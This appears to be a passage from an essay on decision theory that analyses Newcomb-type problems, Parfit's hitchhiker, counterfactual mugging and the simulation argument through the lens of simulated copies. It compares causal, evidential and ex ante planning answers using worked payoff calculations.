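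The difficulty depends on Omega's ability to detect arbitrarily small probabilities. If Omega ran n simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank, the chance of poison would rise smoothly with the chance of drinking, and Omega would usually miss a small enough chance. The best plan would then be to drink with a probability of about 1/(202n), or about one in 20,000 with a hundred simulations, and CDT with thirding would accept it. As n grows, the best plan approaches never drinking, but a CDT agent can no longer accept the best plan once Omega detects any nonzero chance of drinking.

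## Offers in which only the copy may see what you see

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what Omega predicted. Three well-known offers give the agent that information before it chooses. In the first, the agent can see a million dollars in the box. In the second, a driver has already brought the agent out of the desert. In the third, the agent has already lost a coin toss. The agent seems to have nothing left to gain from Omega in any of these cases.

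But Omega had to predict what the agent would do with this knowledge, and one way to do that is to give the same knowledge to a copy. The copy may then see a full box even though Omega never fills the real one, or be told the wrong result of a coin toss. An agent who treats what it sees as proof of the real situation is assuming that it is not the copy. The calculations below assume that the copy wants what is best for the original and follows the same policy.

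### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, an agent that is sure it is the original should take both according to both CDT and EDT, whether the large box is full or empty. The agent can see the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them.

An agent in this problem needs a policy for what to do if the large box is full and if it is empty. If the agent's policy is to take one box when the large box is empty and both when it is full, any prediction Omega makes will be wrong, because filling the box leads the agent to take both and leaving it empty leads the agent to take one. The opposite policy makes every prediction come true. Neal therefore considers the problem not entirely coherent. Omega's prediction influences the choice through what the agent sees, whereas in the standard version it has no influence.

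The trouble disappears if Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a particular scene, rather than which boxes it will actually take. Omega can run a copy, show it that scene, and fill the real box if the copy takes one box. The original's winnings then depend on which scene Omega chooses.

| Agent's policy | The copy sees a full box | The copy sees an empty box | Two copies see one scene each, and both must take one box |
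|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

A perfect predictor can show an agent's simulated copy a scene that never becomes real. For example, if an agent always takes both boxes, only its copy sees a full box.

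1. Omega starts the copy and shows it a simulated box with $1,000,000 inside.
2. The copy takes both boxes.
3. Omega leaves the real box empty.
4. The original sees an empty box, takes both, and leaves with $1,000.

Omega correctly predicted that this agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so the original never gets a full box. The copy saw a million dollars, took both boxes, and could have wrongly concluded that Omega's prediction had failed.

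If the original sees a million dollars left by a perfect predictor, the original must be about to take one box, since Omega would otherwise have left the box empty. This need not be true of the copy. If "you" in the statement of the problem can only mean the original, there is nothing to decide, because an original who sees the money cannot take both boxes. The problem contains a real choice only if the person looking at the money might be the copy, or if we ask which policy is best.

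Now let the agent take seriously that it might be the copy. If it expects to take one box, both the copy and the original see a full box, so its credence is 1/2 for each. Taking one box costs $1,000 if it is the original. If it is the copy, the original gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would collect from an empty box and a full small one. CDT therefore values taking one box at

½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000

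more than taking both. If the agent expects to take both, the original never sees a full box. A committed two-boxer who sees the million should therefore conclude that it is the copy, and then it has every reason to take one box. In general, if the agent takes one box with probability p on seeing the million, the advantage of doing so is

($1,000,000 − $2,000 × p) / (1 + p)

This is positive for every p, so taking both boxes is never stable. EDT reaches the same conclusion in one step. If the agent takes both boxes, it must be the copy and the original gets $1,000, but if it takes only one, the original gets $1,000,000.

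**The copy sees an empty box.** An agent who sees a full box now knows that it is the original and can safely take both boxes. An agent who sees an empty box may be the copy, and if it is, taking only the empty box causes Omega to fill the real one. An agent who always does this never gives up the visible $1,000 in reality, however irrational the choice looks, because only its copy ever sees an empty box. The original finds the million and leaves with $1,001,000, the most that anyone can win.

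CDT recommends this policy once the agent allows for being the copy, and the policy is also ex ante optimal. Omega correctly predicts what the agent would do with an empty box, but the agent acts differently with a full one. Anyone watching would therefore mistakenly think that Omega had predicted wrongly, because it gave a million dollars to someone who took both boxes.

The advice to one-box on seeing a million dollars depends on what Omega shows its copy of the agent. If the agent thinks Omega is equally likely to show the copy a full box or an empty one, its best policy is to always take one box, which is worth $1,000,000. Taking one box in one case and both in the other is worth an average of $500,500, whichever case it one-boxes in.

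When two copies see one scene each, always taking one box is the best policy, but an agent who always takes both may see no reason to switch. If it sees a full box, it concludes that it is the copy shown that scene, and its choice makes no difference because the other copy will take both anyway. If it sees an empty box, taking one box cannot persuade Omega, again because the other copy will take both, and may cost the original $1,000.

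Cooper and colleagues extend their results to agents who can make several different observations. They consider each observation separately and hold the agent's policy for the others fixed. The best policy is still compatible with CDT. Always taking both boxes is also compatible with CDT here, because the agent can gain only by changing what it does in both scenes at once.

An agent can also get the million by committing to one box before it looks. Suppose it deposits $1,001 that it will forfeit if it takes both boxes. Once it sees the million, taking both leaves it $1 worse off than taking one. An EDT agent would make this deposit at any time before looking, because making it is evidence that the box is full. A CDT agent sure of being the original would make it only if Omega had not yet made its prediction.

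### Parfit's hitchhiker

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert and a stranger has stopped beside him. Parfit can promise to pay the stranger a reward when they reach his home, but he cannot lie convincingly. If he knows that he will have no reason to pay once he is safe, the stranger will see through the promise and drive away. Parfit used the case to argue that it can be bad for a person never to act against their own interests.

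Decision theorists usually make the driver a near-perfect predictor. Suppose the reward is $1,000, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, and he cares only about his own welfare. Once he reaches town, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends keeping it, because he knows he was rescued and paying would give him no new evidence about that. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. The ex ante optimal policy is to pay, which is worth $999,000 compared with nothing for refusing.

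To predict by simulation, the driver has to run a copy that believes it has arrived in town. The copy needs memories of a journey that has not happened and, if the copy refuses to pay, never will. The copy has no real journey to compare these memories with, so the driver can invent the scenery, as long as the invented journey gives the copy the same reasons for paying or refusing that the real one would give the original.

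Being in town corresponds to seeing the full box in the scheme where the copy sees a full box. A hitchhiker who always refuses to pay never reaches town, so if he finds himself there, he must be the copy. A hitchhiker who expects to pay has credence 1/2 that he is the copy. If he is the original, paying costs him $1,000. If he is the copy, paying gets the original rescued, which is worth $999,000 after the payment. Under CDT, paying is therefore worth $499,000 more than refusing, as with the transparent boxes.

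Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the hitchhiker should pay. Part of the reason may be moral, since he promised to pay someone who saved his life, while nobody owes Omega anything for filling a box. The payoffs don't include that debt, so a feeling that depends on it does not support one decision theory over another.

The argument from being the copy is weaker if the driver only reads faces, because such a driver might notice a nervous glance without modelling anyone who thinks he is in town. CDT recommends paying only if the hitchhiker's credence that he is the copy is above 1 in 1,000, and an ordinary traveller standing at a cash machine would need some special reason for a credence that high. The ex ante argument does not need any such credence, since the prediction depends on the hitchhiker's policy in either case.

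### Nesov's counterfactual mugging

In the transparent boxes and desert cases, an original who takes one box or pays at least has the prize. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an original who pays gets nothing in return. Omega says that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails.

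Nesov stipulates that Omega is completely honest, that paying will change nothing else in reality, and that the agent will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. The agent therefore cannot assume that many of its counterparts in other worlds are collecting the prize.

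Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who heard of the offer in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, which would make paying the cheaper option after tails. But Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the toss.

The LessWrong Wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging* says that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. An agent sure that it is the original has lost the toss, so paying can neither cause a win nor be evidence of one. Updateless decision theory recommends paying because it judges the decision by its effects under both outcomes of the toss. The entry describes the verdict of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory as apparently undefined.

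Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. It needs the copy only if the coin lands heads, when it has to decide whether to pay out. It must show the copy what the original would see after tails, so it tells the copy that the coin landed tails. Either way, exactly one individual hears the request for $100: the original after tails, or the copy after heads. Halfing and thirding therefore both give the agent credence 1/2 that it is the original and 1/2 that it is the copy.

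If the agent is the original, paying costs $100. If it is the copy, the $100 is simulated, and handing it over causes Omega to give the original $10,000. CDT therefore values paying at

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

more than refusing, which is exactly the ex ante figure. EDT gives the same answer. In the standard Newcomb's problem, CDT with a possible copy found only half of the advantage that a planner sees, because two individuals each made the decision. Here only one individual makes it, so nothing is left out. A credence in being the copy above 1/101, or about 1%, is enough for CDT to recommend paying.

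This agreement requires Omega to lie to the copy, saying that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, and that the copy's answer will change nothing else when $10,000 depends on it. If Omega never says anything false, even to a copy, an agent who hears the request knows it is the original. Nesov says only that Omega can compute what the agent would have done, so Omega might not use a copy at all. In that case, CDT again recommends refusing, although the ex ante value of paying is still $4,950.

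Who runs the copy also matters. Suppose Omega predicts without running a copy, but after the coin lands heads, a friend of the agent creates one and shows it a perfect imitation of Omega asking for $100. The friend is penniless and has no influence over Omega. The agent still has credence 1/2 in being a copy. But under CDT, the expected value of paying is now ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $0 = −$50, because the friend's copy has no effect on what Omega pays.

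An EDT agent also pays in this situation. If it is the friend's copy, its paying is excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment and gave the original $10,000, so paying is again worth $4,950. Without the friend, the agent would be sure that it was the original and would refuse. The friend therefore changes the agent's decision without affecting Omega or either payment, and it is hard to accept the friend's involvement as a reason for paying. This suggests that EDT can match the best policy here by luck, when someone creates the right kind of uncertainty, whereas an ex ante planner would pay with or without the friend.

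### Counting one payment once per simulation

An agent that might be a copy can also talk itself into a bad deal. Change the amounts so that Omega asks for $101 after tails and, after heads, pays only $100 to an agent who would have paid. Paying is now a losing policy, worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $101 = −$0.50

before the toss. Suppose that Omega, for whatever reason, runs N simulations after heads, each of which hears the request for $101. On average, N simulations hear it for every original who does, so a thirder has credence N/(N + 1) in being a simulation. If the agent credits whichever simulation it might be with the whole $100, paying appears to be worth

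(N × $100 − $101) / (N + 1)

With one simulation, this is −$0.50, which is correct. With two, it is ($200 − $101)/3 = $33, so the agent pays. If it plays repeatedly, it loses an average of 50 cents a round, even though it calculates an expected gain each time.

The agent has counted the $100 twice, though the two simulations together bring in only one payment. It can fix this mistake by crediting each simulation only with what its own choice changes. If Omega picks one of the N simulations at random and follows its choice, each is responsible for $100/N on average.

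| Simulations after heads | Apparent value of paying if each counts the whole $100 | Value if they share it | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 2 | $33.00 | −$0.33 | −$0.50 |
| 10 | $81.73 | −$0.09 | −$0.50 |

With the shares corrected, the agent refuses the offer no matter how many simulations Omega runs. The loss it calculates, multiplied by the average number of individuals deciding, (N + 1)/2, always equals the planner's loss of 50 cents.

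A halfer who divides the prize in this way makes the opposite mistake, as in Newcomb's problem with many simulations. In Nesov's original offer, that agent would refuse to pay if Omega ran more than 100 simulations.

Dividing the prize equally works because Omega follows one simulation at random. Suppose instead that Omega runs two simulations and pays the $100 only if both agree to hand over the $101. If the agent expects the other simulation to pay, its refusal would cost the original the entire $100. Under CDT with thirding, paying is then worth $33 in expectation, and this time the agent has miscounted no effects. If it expects the other simulation to refuse, paying gains nothing and loses about $34 in expectation. Both paying and refusing are therefore self-consistent, and an agent who begins more than about 50.5% likely to pay has reason to keep paying.

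Evaluating the whole policy avoids this trap. A planner only has to compare always paying, which loses 50 cents on average, with never paying, which loses nothing. It does not need to decide how much credit each simulation deserves.

### The case against paying

The case for refusing Nesov's offer is simple when the agent is sure that it is the original. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that it lost, so the 1/2 chance of heads in the planner's sum is out of date. People normally want to use what they have learned. The agent is also asked to give up real money for a prize that nobody will ever receive.

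One reply is to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega appears and says it would have given the agent $10,000, but it predicted that the agent would refuse to pay after tails. The agent would then wish to be the sort of person who pays. But a refuser can admit this and still keep the $100, just as Rachel envied Irene and still took the extra $1,000.

Like the two-boxing AI that turns itself into a one-boxer, a CDT agent can keep the $100 and then rewrite its own code to pay after any future toss. If Omega tosses one coin just before the agent thinks of making this change and another just after, the agent refuses to pay for the first and pays for the second, although the terms are identical. A defender of CDT will answer that the timing matters because the agent can influence only the second prediction.

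Forum members also objected that another being, which they called No-mega, might reward the opposite policy. No-mega asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise face Omega's coin. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. Someone who has met neither being may have no idea which is more likely. But in Nesov's problem, Omega has already appeared, and the agent has no similar evidence for No-mega. A planner therefore needs to consider how likely different offers are, though the objection is no reason to refuse Omega's offer in this problem.

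People's reactions depend heavily on how the story is told. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the world and often makes such offers. But Nesov pointed out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be a reason to refuse, since the payer ends up $100 poorer. Willingness to pay a regular visitor is weak evidence about Nesov's case, because a reputation for paying could bring in money later. The LessWrong Wiki notes that even CDT seems to recommend paying when the offer recurs.

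A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a more everyday case. Two lottery tickets remain, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Several readers thought you should repay him, but others pointed out that you have a friendship to maintain and would like Bob to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him. If he would have handed them over regardless, repaying him is kind and perhaps fair, but the choice differs from the one Omega offers.

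Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. It is certain that an agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 and one who always refuses ends up with nothing. The refuser can no longer object that the payer's policy is good only in a world that did not happen, because it is better whichever way the coin lands.

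An EDT agent can pay here without caring about worlds it knows aren't real. The two requests are so similar that paying after tails is strong evidence that it would have paid after heads. Raising the request to $200 after tails weakens that evidence, though an agent that pays after either result still gains at least $9,800. A CDT agent that is sure it is the original refuses in both versions, because it treats what it would have done after the other result as beyond its control.

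Demski and Garrabrant describe a game with the structure of the mugging that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, while Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief. They play only once. Bob sits in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

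Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a whole dollar whenever she draws a high one. If she hides every card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Showing low cards costs her an average of 50 cents, so the best policy is to hide every card. When Alice follows this policy with a low card, she gives up 25 cents to reduce her loss in the case where she draws a high card, even though she knows she didn't draw one.

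Bob does not need a detailed simulation of Alice's brain to do this. When she hides a high card, he only has to ask whether she would have shown a low one. If his reasoning contains anything like a copy of Alice, that copy sees a low card while the real Alice holds a high one. But few card players would seriously wonder whether they existed only in their opponent's reasoning, so Alice's argument for hiding a low card depends almost entirely on whether she should still follow the plan that was best before she looked.

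## Choosing whether to create copies

In the offers so far, Omega decided whether a copy of the agent would exist, but in the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the agent decides. A person, X, stands at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If X presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 identical copies of X, each facing the same screen and the same two buttons. The copies' buttons don't create anyone. X and the copies all know these rules, but until they press a button, none of them knows whether they are X or a copy.

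| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| X receives | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy receives | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All the players are selfish, and because they reason identically, they all press the same button. A copy's choice here affects only its own payoff, whereas in Neal's account of Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent has a reason to care about its choice because that choice puts a million dollars in the original's box.

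### Four answers to one game

Let c be your credence that you are X. Under CDT, pressing "sim" is worth c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.2 and pressing "not sim" is worth c × 0.9 + (1 − c) × 0.1. Pressing "sim" is worth 0.1 more whatever c is, so a CDT agent presses "sim".

A selfish EDT agent asks what it should expect to receive given each choice. If it presses "sim", there are 1,001 players and it has only a 1/1,001 chance of being X:

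1/1,001 × 1 + 1,000/1,001 × 0.2 = 201/1,001, or about 0.2

If the agent presses "not sim", there are no copies, so it must be X and will receive 0.9. It therefore refuses to create the copies. Halfing and thirding agree here because each choice determines how many players there are.

X could also have made a plan before approaching the computer. The best plan is to press "sim", whether one cares only about what X receives or wants the largest total for all the players.

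| Standard | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.1 more, whoever you are | | Sim |
| Selfish EDT | About 0.2 | 0.9 | Not sim |
| X's ex ante plan | 1 | 0.9 | Sim |
| Total over everyone | 201 | 0.9 | Sim |

The EDT figure is also the average payoff per player. Even a single copy would make the EDT agent refuse, since the average would then be 0.6.

### Is refusing a way of managing the evidence?

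One commenter on the post argued that pressing "sim" lowers an agent's expected payoff only by making it unsure who it is, and leaves the person who pressed no worse off. The commenter compared pressing to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would change people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe but not the chance itself. By the same reasoning, an agent who presses "not sim" can be sure that it is X, but its choice did not make it X. Refusing lowered its payoff by 0.1 if it was X all along, and would have done the same if it had been a copy.

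Those who defend refusing reply that this is the two-boxer's dominance argument, which one-boxers reject. According to the post, pressing a button "influences" which player you have been all along, in the same broad sense that one-boxing influences what is in the box.

The analogy works against someone who one-boxes because of the evidence, but not against someone who one-boxes because one-boxers leave richer. Suppose we run the game once with an X who presses "sim" and once with an X who presses "not sim". The first X leaves with 1 and the second with 0.9. The average player does better when X presses "not sim", but only because pressing "sim" adds a thousand players with low payoffs. Those players would not have existed if X had pressed "not sim", so none of them would have received 0.9.

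A selfish EDT agent can reply that it has no reason to care about X's winnings unless it is X, and it doesn't know whether it is. This position is consistent but has odd consequences. The author asks what would happen if the computer ran the copies a year later. An agent who refuses to press could then be certain that it was still this year, while an agent who presses should think it was almost certainly the later year. The author asks whether we could then "choose" the year. A defender of EDT would say that the agent only learns the year from its choice, but the agent is still paying 0.1 for good news about the date.

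Refusing to create copies can have real benefits when the copies would suffer. Another commenter asked whether the answer should change if the copies were horribly punished instead of mildly rewarded. Suppose each copy gets −10 for pressing "sim" and −10.1 for pressing "not sim". CDT still recommends that a selfish agent press "sim", and so does X's selfish plan. But the total over everyone is now −9,999 if the agent presses "sim" and 0.9 if it refuses. Refusing spares a thousand people a bad existence, so it changes the world and not just the agent's beliefs. A selfish EDT agent also refuses, but only because it worries that it might be a copy.

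### Whose payoff counts?

Some readers thought the set-up was contradictory. They argued that physically identical agents must have the same goals, so a goal should rank whole histories of the world and not depend on which agent holds it. One of them imagined a man called D, who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. This reader said D should first change his goal from "I am king" to "D is king", so that his copy will work for him. Another reader objected that the man who steps in might come out as the copy, and would then be working to make someone else king.

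If the copies all wanted X to do well, they would share preferences and the disagreement would disappear, because pressing "sim" would gain 0.1 if the agent was X and make no difference if it was a copy. The author fixed this by making the payoffs money that each player holds at the end, with $10 or $9 for X and $2 or $1 for each copy. The players then have the same goal when it is stated in the first person, and the four standards disagree as before.

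FDT does not settle the matter either. A commenter who tried to extend its predecessor, timeless decision theory, to this game got stuck on the question "best outcome for whom?" The best output is "sim" if the outcome is judged for X, but "not sim" if it is judged for a player who may be anyone on the list.

### When the copies do better by refusing

Several readers suggested reversing the copies' payoffs. Each copy now gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", while X still gets 1 and 0.9. Pressing "sim" gains 0.1 if you are X and loses 0.1 if you are a copy, so CDT recommends it only if your credence that you are X is above 1/2.

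That credence depends on what you expect to do. If you are certain to refuse, there are no copies, so you are X and should press. If you are certain to press, you are almost certainly a copy and should refuse. Neither choice is ratifiable, in the sense that Cooper and colleagues use, but a random one can be. Suppose each player independently presses "sim" with probability p. Your credence that you are X is then

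- under thirding: 1 / (1 + 1,000p), which is 1/2 when p = 0.1%
- under halfing: (1 − p) + p/1,001, which is 1/2 when p is about 50%

Both of these policies are stable. If you become less likely to press, you become more confident that you are X, which makes pressing look better. Becoming more likely to press has the opposite effect.

| | Probability of pressing | Copies on average | X's average payoff |
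|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9001 |
| CDT with halfing | About 50% | About 500 | About 0.95 |
| X's ex ante plan | 100% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Selfish EDT, choosing between the two buttons | 0% | 0 | 0.9 |

With N copies instead of 1,000, the thirder presses with probability 1/N, while the halfer's probability stays close to one half no matter how large N is.

Thirding doesn't lead a CDT agent to X's best plan here, as it did in Newcomb's problem, because the theorem that guaranteed that result assumes every copy is trying to raise the same payoff. If these copies cared about X's payoff instead of their own, none of them would lose anything by pressing, and a CDT agent would press with certainty. So the gap between 0.9001 and 1 comes from the copies' selfishness, not from a mistake about who they are.

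### The simulation argument

The simulation argument, which Nick Bostrom published in 2003, suggests that real people may be in a position like X's. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization recreates its own history in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, sets out the argument as a choice between three options:

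1. Almost all civilizations go extinct before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost all civilizations that could run them have no interest in doing so.
3. We are probably living in one.

Bostrom assumes that a computer can have a mind if it carries out the right processes. He also assumes that we should think we are probably simulated if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people with the same sort of experiences. Simulated people could be that numerous, because by a conservative estimate that Greene reports, one computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second. Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence between the three options, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated.

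The simulation argument also matters for choices that don't create anyone. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues that it raises the importance of helping people in the short term relative to helping the far future. If the simulation ends next century, a project meant to benefit people a million years from now achieves nothing, but a meal given to a hungry person today still feeds someone.

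However, Bostrom wrote in 2006 that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, this would be very strong evidence against the first two options, leaving only the third. Greene agrees. On their view, our decision to run simulations would be evidence that we were already simulated, much as pressing "sim" is evidence of being a copy.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, denies that the evidence must point this way. Drawing on work by the philosopher P. J. Lewis, he imagines a ground-level civilization that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more that run none. Of these 10,101 worlds, only 101 run simulations, and one of those is the ground level. Someone who knew only this much would have a 1 in 10,101 chance of being at ground level. If they then found simulations running in their own world, they should raise that chance to 1 in 101, about a hundred times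 higher.

Seeing one civilization run simulations is still some evidence for Bostrom's side, because it makes it more likely that others do. Thomas concludes that the overall effect is hard to gauge. He allows that the answer may be different if the simulations contain exact duplicates of you, because you then can't use the details of your own life to rule out being in one. The "sim" game involves such duplicates, but a simulation of strangers in a world roughly like ours does not.

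### Building an afterlife

A reader of the "sim" game asked whether humanity should commit to running ancestor simulations whose inhabitants go on to a pleasant afterlife when they seem to die. The reader suggested that doing so might make it more likely that we have such an afterlife ourselves.

The LessWrong post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* develops this into a proposal. The simulated people would be new individuals living in a world much like ours, unable to tell whether it was simulated. After death they would move to a "heaven" that lasted a very long but finite time, where they could rejoin people they had lost. If most people in our position were simulated in this way, we should expect an afterlife too. The post uses made-up figures to show how someone's credence in being simulated might grow from 1% when she learns of the simulation argument to 4% when people start raising money for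 the project, 50% when humanity switches the simulations on, and 95% if nearly all the simulated worlds later run their own simulations.

The title refers to Calvin because some of his followers behave as the saved would, although they believe that God has already chosen whom to save. According to the post, one-boxers are likely to find the project especially attractive because they already act to fit a settled outcome.

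The rules give different answers in a small example. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 1 to the person who lives it, helping to build the simulations reduces that value by 0.1, and the afterlife is worth 10. Building produces 1,000 simulated people for each original, and everyone faces the same choice without knowing whether they are an original or a simulation.

| Standard | Build | Do not build |
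|---|---|---|
| CDT, selfish | 0.1 less, whoever you are | |
| Selfish EDT | About 10.9 | 1 |
| The originals' ex ante plan | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total over everyone | 10,900.9 | 1 |

In the "sim" game, a selfish EDT agent paid to avoid evidence that it was a poorly paid copy. Here it pays to obtain evidence that it is a simulated person with an afterlife. A selfish CDT agent won't pay, because if it is an original, it will have no afterlife however many simulations it builds, and if it is simulated, its simulators have already decided whether it gets one. An FDT agent would have to know whether those simulators used the same decision procedure as its own, which is a far stronger condition than their also liking the idea of heaven.

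Building the simulations does affect the people it creates, and a two-boxer can support it for their sake, as the post says. But this effect also supports the objection that the reader who first raised the idea called by far the strongest. The simulations have to resemble our world closely enough that their inhabitants can't tell the difference, so the builders would have to reproduce disease, bereavement and war that they could otherwise leave out.

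*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* also points out that two-boxers can take comfort from the project without joining it. If they see that many people want to build such simulations, they have ordinary evidence that people one level up wanted the same. This is right, but other people's enthusiasm gives a CDT agent no reason to become enthusiastic itself.

One commenter on the post gave a smaller example of the idea. A man will lose his job tomorrow unless a quantum event with a probability of 1/1,000 occurs. He decides to run a million simulations of himself in his present state, and the event happens in all of them. If he gives equal credence to being the original or any one of the simulations, his chance of losing the job falls to about one in a million. But the simulations only add a million people who keep simulated jobs, and the original still loses his job 999 times in 1,000.

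Another commenter worried that, if the proposal were right, we should be surprised to find ourselves still on Earth. If an afterlife lasts a thousand times as long as the life before it, a simulated person spends nearly all their time in heaven. The objection counts moments in heaven among those in which we might have found ourselves. Like the Doomsday Argument, it depends on a choice of whom to count as fellow observers, and someone who counts only people with earthly experiences like ours can reject it.

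The post's last argument depends on the size of the possible reward. Nozick thought that one-boxers would take both boxes if the visible sum were $900,000, and that two-boxers would take only the opaque box if it were $1. People seem to hedge between decision theories when the stakes are uneven enough. So even a two-boxer who thinks building is very unlikely to help secure their own afterlife might contribute, since the reward could be trillions of lifetimes. But anyone who gives this much weight to remote possibilities also has to consider the bad ones.

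### Greene's warning about termination

Greene describes one such possibility, that if we are simulated, our simulators may end our world when we switch on simulations of our own. Simulated computers ultimately run on a real computer at the basement level, his term for unsimulated reality. If simulated civilizations could run their own simulations, and so on without limit, the real computer would run out of resources. Programmers today usually shut down a runaway program. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that its computers failed or its people lost interest, but this might spoil the research for which they built it.

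Greene examines the choice through the case of Margaret, a computer scientist. She has written a program that would run millions of simulations of her own past, varying the initial conditions and chance events. If a simulated Margaret decides to run the program, her simulation ends at once. Otherwise she lives out a natural lifespan. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is at the basement level and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it a value of 0.

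An EDT agent doesn't run the program, because running it would be evidence that she is one of the many simulated Margarets. For a CDT agent, running it is better only if her credence that she is at the basement level is above 1/2. This is the same condition as in the reversed "sim" game, and it is circular in the same way, because the more certain she is that she will run the program, the more dangerous running it looks. According to Greene, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce would conclude that CDT recommends neither running it nor refraining. Greene thinks that running it would plainly be irrational.

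If Margaret can randomise, the earlier calculation gives an answer. Suppose a million simulated Margarets reach the decision whenever the real one runs the program. A thirder then runs it with probability one in a million and a halfer with probability about one half. The halfer's probability is so high because Greene deliberately made the program's results as good as death is bad. If death is a million times as bad as the results are good, the halfer's probability falls to about one in a million and the thirder's to one in a trillion.

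Unlike the simulated builder in the afterlife example, a simulated Margaret can affect her own fate, because running the program causes her death. Refusing does not move her to the basement level, but it keeps her alive if she is simulated. Greene also thinks that if Margaret expects to refuse, for reasons that would apply equally at the basement level, she should conclude that she is not simulated, since the real Margaret would also have refused to run the program.

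To apply this to humanity, Greene uses a standard from ordinary scientific practice. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, they would have needed extreme rewards to justify running it. Thomas's criticism doesn't affect this part of the argument, which does not require our simulations to be evidence that we are simulated. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that we are already simulated, as Bostrom estimates, and that simulators would end one in a hundred such worlds for running simulations. The risk is then about 0.33%, more than 300 times the figure for the collider. The one in a hundred is a guess, but it would have to be too high by a large factor for the risk to be acceptable.

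Greene considers the hope that simulators would move us to paradise when they ended our world. He regards this hope, without evidence about the simulators' moral beliefs, as close to speculative theology. This is awkward for supporters of the afterlife project, because the same act that is supposed to give them evidence of heaven might also end their world.

### Dr. Evil and the duplicate

Copies can also serve as a threat. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

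Dr. Evil and Dup have the same memories and experiences, so Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being either of them. He might object that he is in his battlestation, where nobody can reach him, and that Dup's troubles are not his concern. Elga replies that Dup would reason the same way and be wrong. If torture is worse than abandoning his plans, Dr. Evil should surrender.

Refusing to press "sim" is a way of managing the evidence, but surrendering would cause Dr. Evil to avoid torture if he is Dup. CDT and selfish EDT therefore agree that he should surrender. Before the message arrived, he would have planned to ignore it, because no threat to a duplicate can harm the man on the moon. If the Force knew that he would follow this plan, it would have had no reason to create Dup.

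Elga defends the equal credences with an argument about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had no effect on the duplication.
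3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Only one set of credences satisfies all three.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

The second and third claims make "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" each nine times as likely as "heads and Al", so the two tails cases are equally likely, at 45% each. The two heads cases get 5% each, so Al's credence that he is Al rather than the duplicate is 1/2.

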